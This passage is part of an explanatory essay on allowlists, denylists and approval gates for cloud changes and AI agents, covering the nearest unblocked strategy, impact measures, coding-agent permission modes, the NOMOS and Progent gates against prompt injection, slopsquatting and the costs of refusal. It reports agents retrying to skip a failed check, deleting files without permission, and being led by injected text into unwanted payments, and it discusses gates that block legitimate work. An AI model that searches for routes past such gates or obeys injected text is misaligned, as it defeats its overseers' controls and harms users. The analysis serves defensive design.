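and the gate gets more permissive with every edit. Suppose each entry has a 5% chance of covering something dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that a list of n entries has at least one such hole is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 entries and 92% for 50. Real entries aren't independent and 5% is only an illustration, but the direction holds for any list that nobody prunes.

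Companies appear to grant many cloud permissions that go unused. For its 2022 cloud threat report, Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 identities at 200 organisations and found that 99% of cloud users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, which it defined as those unused for 60 days or more. The company sells tools for managing permissions. Sixty days is also a short period, since a yearly audit or disaster recovery may need a permission that nobody has used for months.

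Some allowlists permit too much from the start, rather than becoming too broad as they grow. *Beyond the YAML File* cites a study in which 99.8% of GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed because they used the default, which granted both read and write access.

Pinning also makes the list grow, because each update adds a new digest. If nobody removes the old digest, the gate will still pass that version after a flaw is found in it. But removing it breaks any project that still uses that version, so people have a reason to put it off.

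If maintainers approve every request to add an entry, an allowlist eventually blocks only what nobody has asked for. That is close to default-permit, although the requests leave a record of who wanted each entry and why. If each entry had an expiry date, someone would have to ask to keep it rather than to remove it. But an entry that expires unnoticed can cause a false block at a bad time, such as during the one recovery a year that needs it.

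### Can an audit find the errors?

Defenders of allowlists can reply that all these failures are confined to a finite list. A reviewer can read a whole allowlist, but not everything a denylist lets through. This helps after an incident. When CISA told organisations to find every project that had used tj-actions during the attack, a company with a current list of approved actions and their commits would have had a good start.

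But a finite list can permit an open-ended set of content and code. Reviewing an entry for a web domain means examining everything the domain hosts, which the site owners in the 2016 study evidently hadn't done. Reviewing an action means also reviewing any actions it calls, and any that those call. Even a thorough review of a tag is out of date once the tag is moved to different code.

A lockfile partly solves this problem because it lists the nested actions and pins their content, so a review stays valid until someone edits the file. The reviewer still has to recognise bad code. GitHub states that locking a dependency doesn't determine whether it is safe.

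Companies also keep more than one copy of a list. Software projects often maintain separate branches of their code for older releases, each with its own workflow files. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 69,865 security fixes to workflows in 24,238 projects and checked whether each fix had reached the release branches. Of the 474,490 branches, 47.3% still had the weakness. Excluding branches that lacked the workflow file, the share was 74.0%. For unpinned actions, it was 91.6%.

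The maintainers had already found and fixed these weaknesses in the main branch. When they later deliberately carried a fix over to another branch, the median delay was 243 days. Some of the neglected branches may matter little, since only 53.7% of the vulnerable ones in a sample had received any commits in the previous two years. Still, an auditor who read only the main branch would have found no problem with the list, even though people were still building software from the other branches.

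## Does it matter if the proposer is an AI?

When a gate rejects an engineer's change, the engineer usually complains, asks for a new entry or gives up. An AI agent can instead propose a slightly different change every few seconds until one passes, so the gate's earlier rejections influence which changes it receives next.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy". The argument runs as follows:

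1. An agent compares its options by how well they serve its goal and picks the best one, X.
2. People dislike X, so they prohibit it.
3. Options that resemble X usually share whatever made it score well.
4. The agent therefore moves to the best option that remains, which is often a close relative of X with the same drawback.
5. People prohibit that one too, and the cycle repeats whenever the agent gains new options.

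Let V(x) be the agent's score for option x, and N the denylist. The agent chooses

x* = the option outside N with the highest V(x).

Adding x* to N removes one option and leaves V unchanged, so the agent still favours whatever lies close to x*.

Yudkowsky expects the problem only when three conditions hold. First, the agent chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some similar way. Second, there are too many options for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight for a substitute, but nobody can do that for every command on a computer. Third, people lack an exact test for what they want. A chess program doesn't need a list of bad moves, because checkmate defines its goal exactly. Cloud systems have no such test, because a gate can't compute whether a change will "expose nothing that matters".

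Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko provided an early example in a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but players had made them only in desperation. The tournament's directors made swapping slower for 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of them made it advantageous for damaged ships to sink themselves rather than slow the fleet.

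Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should work within a conservative set of approved strategies rather than choose from every strategy that isn't prohibited. Saltzer reached the same conclusion because he worried about overlooked objects. An agent that searches for options makes such oversights worse, because when the prohibited options are blocked, it is left with the ones people overlooked.

### Could the agent learn from its prohibitions?

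Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, suggested that an agent might infer what a series of prohibitions has in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. Eventually the robot ought to conclude that it shouldn't break any vase. Armstrong pointed out that even the first rule takes some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. He left open whether enough examples could teach an agent restrictions that nobody had written, and whether it might learn to manipulate the rule-writer instead.

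One reader thought neural networks might do this naturally, because they tend to learn simple rules and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. For example, if a person rewards an agent by pressing a button, the rule "get the button pressed" fits the evidence very well.

Another objection was that a sensible person would prohibit breaking things in general. That is good advice for anyone writing a denylist, and Acme's rule against public storage in any resource type follows it. But somebody still has to translate the general rule into specific fields, and the Kubernetes and Terraform cases show how easily they can miss one.

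### Listing effects instead of actions

In 2018 Alex Turner, another AI researcher, proposed listing the effects an agent may have instead of the actions it may take:

1. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is, for example 80% likely to be a vase.
2. People show it examples of acceptable changes, which form the allowlist.
3. After each action, the agent updates its estimates.
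4. If probability has moved from "vase" to "broken vase" and the list doesn't include that change, the agent incurs a penalty in proportion to the shift.

The list treats a change and its reverse separately, so it can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. It covers what happens to the vase, regardless of the method, so nobody has to foresee every way to break one.

Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each at most five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects on its way to the goal. With moderate sensor noise, the agent with the list broke none and finished every level. The result shows only that the mechanism works in small worlds where somebody has already sorted everything into objects.

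Turner himself listed several gaps. Wiping a hard drive with a magnet leaves it looking like a hard drive, so the agent would receive no penalty. An agent might also spread a change over a long time so that it looked like noise. His most serious worry was "clinginess". The penalty counts changes that anybody makes, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things.

In *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, a discussion of the proposal, the commenter Abram considered clinginess the most damning flaw, because a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved agent behave badly. A second commenter suggested penalising only changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that this wouldn't quite work, since people also react to what the agent does. The second commenter also doubted that anyone could list all the important consequences of a task such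 as curing a disease, and mentioned a related method in which the agent asks a person about effects outside the list.

A gate on a Terraform plan already does something like this, because it checks what will exist after the change. It has a gap like the hard drive's, since the plan shows that a bucket will become public but not whether it holds press photographs or medical records. An agent that runs commands directly usually gives the gate only the text of the command, without a preview of the result.

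### Does search defeat allowlists too?

An agent may propose an unforeseen action by accident, because it misremembers a name or solves a problem in an odd way. It may also propose one because the gate has refused everything more obvious and it is searching for an alternative. A denylist works much better against accidents than against this kind of search.

A denylist with one gap can prevent nearly all accidents but only delay an agent that keeps trying alternatives. Suppose there are 100 ways to share a folder of customer records that would also expose it to the internet, and a denylist blocks 99 of them. An agent that picks one at random and stops if it is blocked will expose the folder 1% of the time. An agent that works through them in random order will always expose it, taking 50.5 attempts on average.

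A search can also find a hole in an allowlist. If one approved entry is too broad, an agent that tries everything on the list will find it. Entries that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. With 20 approved actions there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences of five, and the person who approved the actions didn't review those sequences.

*overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a discussion of Turner's later work, gives an example of such a combination. An agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which breaks it a few moments later. If the list permits putting vases on belts, the agent receives no penalty. That entry would be sensible in a vase factory, so the list's author has to know where each belt leads. A commenter there expected an agent to channel its impact through side effects too hard to model, caused by permitted changes.

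An allowlist limits where a search can go, though it doesn't stop the search. Whoever writes the allowlist can also keep cutting it until they understand everything on it. That doesn't work for a denylist, because its writers need to understand everything they left off.

Whether today's agents search in this sense is partly a matter of degree. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that hit a failed check during a deployment and retried in a way that skipped the check. One retry is far fewer than 50, and the agent may only have been trying to finish its task. But an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle can end up at the nearest unblocked option without any ill intent.

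An attacker can also study the gate's rules, find an action they miss, and try to get an agent to propose it through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads the text may follow them.

### How coding agents sort commands

Coding agents typically use allow, ask and deny rules like Claude Code's, and a command that matches no rule usually falls under "ask". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

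Other products let the user choose the default. Seqera's *Command approval* describes a "basic" mode that runs safe, read-only commands and requires approval for everything else, and a "full" mode that runs everything except dangerous commands. A newly installed program would therefore need approval in basic mode, but would run without it in full mode unless Seqera's software recognised it as dangerous.

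Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 public denylists for AI agents and found that, depending on the operation, 69.0–98.6% left some equivalent command unblocked.

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so several products now have an automatic mode in which a second AI model judges unlisted commands. When a user turns on this mode in Claude Code, the software drops any of the user's allow rules that Anthropic knows would let the agent run arbitrary code. This is a denylist of allowlist rules, and Anthropic calls it "best-effort". An overly broad rule of a kind that Anthropic hasn't anticipated would stay in force.

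Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar mode for the data company's agent. Deny and ask rules still apply, and if the model that judges commands fails, the agent goes back to asking the user.

#### What Cursor did with its denylist

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used to let users list commands that the agent must not run automatically. Cursor's *Changelog* for version 1.3 includes "removing denylist (in favor of allowlists)" among its security improvements. The change dates from about July 2025. In *Executes commands without permission*, the user positron reported a bug in a build from July 23, and a reply mentioned that the denylist would soon be removed. The agent had deleted a file without permission, apparently after an update switched on automatic running. Neither kind of list would have helped much if the software had changed the setting that controls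 when the list is checked.

In versions before 1.3, the allowlist also had a flaw that let an attacker run unlisted commands without approval, according to *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

Cursor has since moved away from relying on an allowlist alone. Cursor's *Run Modes* sets out three modes:

- **Allowlist** runs listed actions and asks about the rest, although users can also let supported commands run in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.
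- **Auto-review**, the recommended default since May 2026, runs listed actions immediately and puts other commands in the sandbox where possible. An AI model judges whatever remains.
- **Run Everything** has no gate.

Prohibitions have returned in a looser form. A user of Auto-review can write an instruction such as "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first", and the model that judges commands will lean towards blocking those commands. This is close to Armstrong's idea, because the model can apply the instruction to commands the user never thought of, though it can also misjudge them. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns against treating the mode as a security boundary and recommends the plain allowlist for strict control.

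Separate protections in Cursor can also require approval before the agent deletes files or changes anything outside the project. These restrict effects, so nobody has to list every command that deletes a file, but Cursor's software still has to recognise the deletion.

### From a written policy to a gate

Many companies already have written policies for their staff, such as an airline's rules for changing a booking. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that turns such a document into a gate on an agent's tool calls, which are the requests it sends to other software. The program works in four stages:

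1. It splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, using conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
3. Automatic checks repair or reject rules that can't work, and the program keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. The program writes the surviving rules to a file, which the gate applies without calling a model.

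A rule blocks a tool either while a condition holds, as in "no changes to basic economy bookings", or until one holds, as in "no changes until the customer confirms". If the gate lacks the facts it needs, a "while" rule lets the call through and an "until" rule blocks it. The program therefore prefers "until" rules for confirmations and authorisations. The gate takes its facts only from the tools' results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer agreed.

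#### Rules that blocked too much

The retail policy required the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, either by email address or by name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have helped anyone. An automatic check, which compares the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy it, removed those two from the rule before the gate went into use.

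The same fault appeared in 4 of the 53 retail rules that the model proposed. Structural faults of all kinds affected 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that resulted could not work. A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. One of its rules would have refused all calls to the 14 airline tools until the agent authenticated the customer, but the airline had no tool for doing that.

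The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools. They also don't test whether a rule means the same thing as the policy. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

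#### Fewer violations

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, which supplied the policies. They counted violations with separate, hand-written rules, to avoid marking the gate against itself:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that violated policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
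| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The size of the improvement depends partly on how strictly one interprets the policies. The most common violation was making a change without a fresh confirmation from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the retail rate with the gate falls to 5.3%. The reductions are still substantial, at 14-fold for the airline and 2.6-fold for retail.

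The airline agent remained useful with the gate, although it made only a third as many changes. Many of the changes it made without the gate were violations that spoiled the task. With the gate, it completed more tasks when given a single attempt at each, but that increase could be due to chance. It was significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

The gate passes any call that no rule covers. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke the clauses about where refunds may go and about exchanging an item for itself. The program had produced no rule for either clause. If the program misses a sentence in a company's policy, the gate doesn't enforce that sentence, and nobody gets an error message.

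#### Useful work lost

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injections, using a benchmark called AgentDojo. Its tasks involve banking, travel bookings, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email and files:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with gate | Useful tasks completed when not under attack, without and with gate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
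| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | 76.2 |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but those in the workspace and Slack are not. The main rule in these settings is an allowlist of targets, which lets the agent send things only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named or, in banking, to payees already in the account's history. Bank customers mostly pay people who meet that test. But Slack users ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent has to read the channel to find the link. The gate treats a link found this way the same whether it came from a colleague or an attacker.

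These attack figures are weaker evidence than the airline and retail results. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and several clauses in the travel, workspace and Slack policies name things that the benchmark's attacks target. They also revised the banking policy once, after the first version prevented too much useful work.

Some unwanted payments went through even when the measured attack success rate was 0.0%. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent made a payment that the attacker's text had prompted, but sent it to someone already in the account's history. The gate allowed it because the payee was on the allowlist. With a second model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totaled $41,250. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the customer would still consider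 them harmful. Yu and colleagues add that a real attacker might first send the victim a small payment. If the gate treated the sender of that payment as a known payee, the attacker would be on the allowlist without anyone's approval.

### A new list for every task

The gate described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite default and blocks any tool call that matches no rule. It also applies prohibitions before permissions. A language model writes a new set of rules for each task, so entries don't accumulate over the years.

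In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's latest email says. The first allowlist permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read email, look up Slack details and post a message. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection, an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The list doesn't permit sending email, so the gate blocks the forwarding.

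The difficulty is that Alice's instructions and the stranger's arrive in the same way, as text that the agent reads. Progent therefore treats additions and removals differently. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules permit and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, a new version takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this without relying on the model's judgement. Any update that would enlarge the set needs approval from a person or a rule set in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

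On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. However, these tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the results depended on the model declining to propose bad expansions and show little about how well a careful approver would do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of an earlier version, whose updates depended on the model to filter out malicious instructions. It also warned that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

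When Progent refuses a call, it returns a standard message with instructions to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This helps when the agent has strayed and a legitimate route exists, but it also explicitly encourages the agent to look for the nearest unblocked strategy. The message makes sense only because Progent refuses calls by default. With a denylist, the same message would steer the agent towards whatever the list had missed.

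#### The two gates compared

Yu and colleagues ran Progent's public code on the same banking tasks and with the same model as their own gate:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

This is one team's test of a rival system on 16 tasks, and the gap in tasks completed without an attack could be chance, but the explanation for the attacks is more informative. Most attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill", which don't name a payee. A list written from the request alone can't specify the payee, so the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS took its rule about payees from the bank's policy, which applied however the customer phrased the request. In one of these tasks, the rule also blocked the legitimate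 payment because the payee's number appeared only in the bill.

The gate with the permissive default stopped more attacks, but this result depended on whether the gate checked the payee. As the first section showed, the default makes no difference when the set of options is fixed and the rules cover it. Here, every banking tool that could change anything had at least one NOMOS rule, and the benchmark added no new tools.

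If the bank added a tool for opening credit lines, NOMOS would by default allow calls to it until somebody compiled a rule for it. Progent would refuse them unless a list permitted the tool, but the model that writes the lists sees every available tool, so it might permit the new one as soon as it was added.

| System and mode | What happens to a call that no rule mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | a person decides, in most cases |
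| Claude Code, auto mode | a second model usually decides |
| Cursor, Allowlist | a person decides, or the command runs in a sandbox |
| Cursor, Auto-review | it runs in a sandbox, or a second model decides |
| Cursor, Run Everything | it runs |
| Seqera, basic | a person decides, unless it is safe and read-only |
| Seqera, full | it runs, unless it is dangerous |
| Progent | the gate refuses and suggests trying something else |
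| NOMOS | it runs |

### Packages that don't exist

AI models also produce novelty without any searching. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made components that they download by name from public registries. When a language model writes code, it sometimes calls for a package that doesn't exist. If someone has registered a malicious package under that name, whoever runs the installation command downloads it. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

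Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models to measure how often models name packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026) recounts in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models invented 21.7%. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

Churilov repeated the experiment with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, so the best recent models do about as well as the best of 2024, and the one open model no longer stands out. The rate also depends on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer. These models invented packages in 0–10% of routine tasks, but in 40–73% of tasks designed to make them do so.

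A denylist can't keep up with the package names that models invent. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so a list compiled from today's models would probably miss most of what next year's invent. A short list could still easily block the names most attractive to attackers. Churilov found 104 names that all five recent models invented, and an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of all five. But even a short list has to be compiled carefully. An earlier version of Churilov's had 127 names, 26 of which came from correct code that used a real package under a slightly different name.

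Checking that a package exists is another obvious defence, and it is the first step in Raj and Sahu's detector. But once an attacker registers the name, the package passes this check and installing it becomes dangerous. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second step to assess whether the name and its registry entry look suspicious.

Churilov found that within six months, people had registered about 1% of the package names that models had invented, and not all of those registrations were malicious. If every invented name were equally common, a model that invents 4% of the package names it suggests would suggest a newly registered one about once in every 2,500 names. But attackers have reason to pick the common names, so the real risk could be higher. At least 23 names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

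An allowlist of approved packages blocks an invented name whether or not anyone has registered it. The list has to name the packages themselves, not just the registries they come from. The default network allowlist for Cursor's sandbox includes the main Python and JavaScript registries, so a command inside the sandbox can fetch a malicious package from an approved address. A package allowlist would block that download unless the agent had asked to add the package and someone had approved its plausible name without checking who published it.

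## What does refusing the unknown cost?

In one of the weeks imagined earlier, Acme's combined gate delayed nine harmless dashboards and blocked one data share that would have published customer records. If each delay cost $200 in staff time and the leak would have cost $50,000, the delays cost Acme $1,800, far less than the leak. With 900 harmless dashboards for each such data share, the delays would have cost $180,000, and letting everything through would have been cheaper.

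### The break-even rule

Let q be the chance that an unlisted change is harmful, H the expected harm if it passes, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one, such as the time an engineer spends waiting and asking for approval. On average, passing an unlisted change costs qH and refusing it costs (1 − q)B. Refusing is therefore cheaper when qH > (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

q > B / (B + H).

Suppose B is $200 throughout Acme. On systems that hold customer records, H is $50,000, so refusing is cheaper if more than about 0.4% of unlisted changes are harmful. In a test environment filled with invented data, H is $2,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%. With 50 unlisted changes a month in each place, and q at 1%, the monthly costs are:

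| | Customer records | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all 50 | 50 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $25,000 | 50 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $1,000 |
| Refuse all 50 | 50 × 0.99 × $200 = $9,900 | 50 × 0.99 × $200 = $9,900 |
| Effect of refusing | saves $15,100 | loses $8,900 |

The table leaves out maintenance costs. If an allowlist cost Acme $16,000 a month more to maintain than a denylist, Acme would lose money by using the allowlist, even on the systems with customer records.

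The table also counts B for every refusal, although one approval covers later changes of the same kind. If the 50 changes in the test environment were of only ten kinds, and someone approved each harmless kind before the next change of that kind arrived, Acme would pay for about ten refusals. Refusing would then lose $980 a month instead of $8,900. The speed of approval therefore matters almost as much as the number of approvals needed.

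### What moves the answer

The same arithmetic shows what happens when conditions change. The last column gives the average saving from refusing a single unlisted change:

| Situation | q | H | B | Break-even q | Saving per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 1% | $50,000 | $200 | 0.4% | $302 |
| Test environment | 1% | $2,000 | $200 | 9.1% | −$178 |
| Test environment, searching agent | 20% | $2,000 | $200 | 9.1% | $240 |
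| Customer records, slow review | 1% | $50,000 | $2,000 | 3.8% | −$1,480 |
| Customer records, urgent repair | 1% | $50,000 | $30,000 | 37.5% | −$29,200 |

An agent that searches for a way past the gate raises q, because the gate has already refused its more obvious proposals. When q is 20%, refusing is worthwhile even in the test environment. But the formula assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, and an agent that finds another route will cause it anyway. The $240 is therefore an upper limit for a gate that the agent can bypass.

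Slow review raises B. If approval takes ten days instead of one and each day costs $200, refusing becomes the more expensive choice even when customer records are at stake. An urgent repair raises B much further. For the online shop whose database had run out of space, B was a night's sales, and the gate should have refused the repair only if the chance of harm was above one in three. For an AI agent, B can be most of the value of its work, as in the Slack tests where a gate stopped nearly all useful tasks.

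H depends on how long a harmful change goes unnoticed. With B at $200 and q at 1%, letting unlisted changes through is cheaper as long as H stays below $19,800. If an unwanted server costs $1,000 a day, letting the change through is cheaper if somebody finds the server within 19 days, but refusing it is cheaper if nobody does for three months. Not all harm builds up steadily. A stranger can copy a public bucket in its first hour, so finding the bucket on the second day doesn't help much.

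### How often do changes go wrong?

Few companies know q for their unlisted changes, but there are figures for changes in general. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority collected 2019 records from 23 financial firms, covering more than a million changes to working systems. Its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) found that 1.6% of the changes led to an incident, as did 3.8% of those the firms classed as major.

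If q is 1.6%, Acme should refuse unlisted changes on systems that hold customer records and permit them in the test environment. But q depends on which harm is being counted, so a company has to decide that before estimating it. Only 14% of the incidents affected customers. If only those cost $50,000, q falls to 1.6% × 14%, or about 0.2%, which is below the 0.4% threshold, and permitting becomes cheaper in both places.

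The real q may also be higher. The changes in the FCA's figures had already passed each firm's review, and most were presumably of familiar kinds. Firms rated projects as high risk when they used technology new to the organisation, which describes many unlisted changes. The FCA also defined an incident as an interruption, a loss of quality or a faulty component, so a storage bucket that worked perfectly while exposing customer records might not have been counted.

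### The work of keeping a list

Salesforce built its allowlist generator because it found writing such lists for AWS "very difficult and error-prone". An engineer would start a spreadsheet from AWS's documentation of which services met a compliance standard, such as the one for card payments. The documentation named services inconsistently and omitted the names that AWS's permission system uses, so the engineer had to match them by hand. Whoever kept the spreadsheet became the list's unofficial owner, and colleagues had to message them to request changes.

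The tool reduces this to one command. By default it approves only services that meet six standards, and an administrator can add or remove services by name. It saves labour partly by checking whether a service is certified, which a program can look up, instead of whether the company needs it. The resulting list can include dozens of services that the company has never used. Somebody also has to rerun the tool and install the new policy before a newly certified service becomes available.

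A product can also change its name in the permission system while customers think of it as the same product. AWS's web application firewall (WAF), which filters traffic to websites, has three such names: `waf`, `waf-regional` and `wafv2`. In *Is there a list of APIs for all AWS Services*, a question on AWS's help forum, David asked for a list that a program could check regularly. David wanted every version of WAF to be available from its launch, and worried that a future "waf3" would stay blocked until a colleague complained. The only person who answered suggested denying everything not on the list, but David was already doing that, and it was the cause of the worry. Although "waf3" is hypothetical, an allowlist that named only `waf` and `waf-regional` would have blocked `wafv2` in the same way.

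Official cost ratings exist for allowlists of programs on office computers, which security staff call application control. In ASD's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, rates 37 measures. Four of them bear on the choice of default:

| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
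| Application control | essential | medium | high | medium |
| Antivirus that recognises known malware | limited | low | low | low |
| Patching applications | essential | low | high | high |
| Continuous detection and response | excellent | low | very high | very high |

The antivirus is a denylist, and it is cheaper than the allowlist in every respect. But a company that lets unknown things through must quickly detect the harmful ones to keep H down, and ASD rates that work as more expensive than either list. Most large companies pay for some detection anyway, so only the extra spending counts against the denylist. The ratings date from 2017 and reflect the agency's judgement rather than measured costs. They still suggest that upkeep is a weaker objection to allowlists than people often assume, since maintaining an allowlist takes less work than keeping applications patched.

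### How many organisations manage it?

Australia has required its government departments and similar bodies to use application control since July 2022, as one of eight basic measures. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) surveys them every year and grades each measure from level 0 to level 3. The rules require level 2. Government-owned companies and other public bodies may choose to take part in the survey.

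ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) reports that 52% of Commonwealth entities had reached level 2 for application control in 2021–22. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) gives 57% for 2022–23, 36% for 2023–24 and 48% for 2024–25. Only two of the eight measures scored lower in 2024–25, while 81% of entities had reached level 2 for restricting macros, the small programs inside Office documents.

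ASD tightened the requirements for level 2 in November 2023, so the fall to 36% doesn't mean that a fifth of these bodies abandoned their allowlists. Organisations now had to review their rules every year and add a list of programs that Microsoft recommends blocking. The change responded to attackers' increasing misuse of legitimate programs already on a computer, which an allowlist may well approve. An organisation could therefore have a complete allowlist and still miss level 2 because it had no denylist or hadn't reviewed its entries. The drop suggests that many had built a list without maintaining it.

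In 2025, 59% of respondents told ASD that old technology had hampered their work on the eight measures, down from 71% a year earlier. When asked for the main reason they still used it, 34% named a lack of dedicated funding, 18% the lack of a workable replacement, and 2% a shortage of skilled staff. ASD didn't ask these questions about application control separately, so the answers can't show what holds back allowlists in particular. The figures also rely on the organisations' own assessments.

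Later figures may not be comparable because ASD launched a successor to the eight measures in October 2026. It is keeping both sets of guidance during the transition. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the successor gives organisations more freedom to choose how they achieve a result, instead of prescribing fixed controls.

### What approval does to delivery

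When a gate refuses an unlisted change, somebody usually has to approve it. Many companies require approval from outside the team that proposed the change, such as from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews changes. *Streamlining change approval*, which DORA, a research programme on software delivery, based partly on its 2019 report, links outside approval to slower delivery and finds no evidence that it is associated with fewer failed changes.

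DORA also describes how delay can increase risk. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches. A larger batch affects more of the system and makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault. In the formula, slow approval raises B for the waiting change and can raise q and H for the eventual release. If a company responds to the resulting failures by adding more approvals, the batches grow again.

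*The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (High Scalability, 2023) reports that *Accelerate* (2018), a book by researchers behind the same programme, found outside approval to be worse than having no approval process at all. Outside approval reportedly correlated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from faults, but not with the share of changes that failed. A survey by Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, likewise found that approval chains with a committee drawn from several departments were always associated with slow delivery.

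These surveys can't show that approval causes the delay or fails to prevent harm. Companies with fragile systems may release slowly and set up boards because their changes keep failing. If the boards then brought their failure rates down to average, a survey would show no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards had helped. Counts of failed changes also miss rare leaks that nobody notices. DORA studied people reviewing changes, whereas an automatic allowlist passes a listed change in seconds and delays only the rest.

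The FCA's records, which don't rely on people's opinions of their own company, support part of DORA's case. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer and milder incidents. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Their reviews may have been a formality, or they may have improved changes by making engineers prepare more carefully for questions. Firms with longer-established arrangements for governing change also did better. With only 23 firms, none of these comparisons is conclusive.

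#### Approving a kind of change in advance

IT departments have long avoided much of this delay with "standard changes", which are routine, low-risk changes such as adding disk space to a server. Managers approve each kind of change once, along with the procedure for making it, and staff can then make it without asking. The catalogue of standard changes is an allowlist, and any change outside it goes to a reviewer.

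Suppose Acme makes 1,000 changes a month and each review costs $200. Reviewing them all would cost $200,000. If 950 follow a standard procedure, Acme can review only the other 50, for $10,000, and the reviewers have twenty times as long for each. DORA lists "treating all changes equally" among the common mistakes because reviewers then can't concentrate on the risky ones. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) includes automatic approval of smaller operational changes among its improvements based on the FCA's findings.

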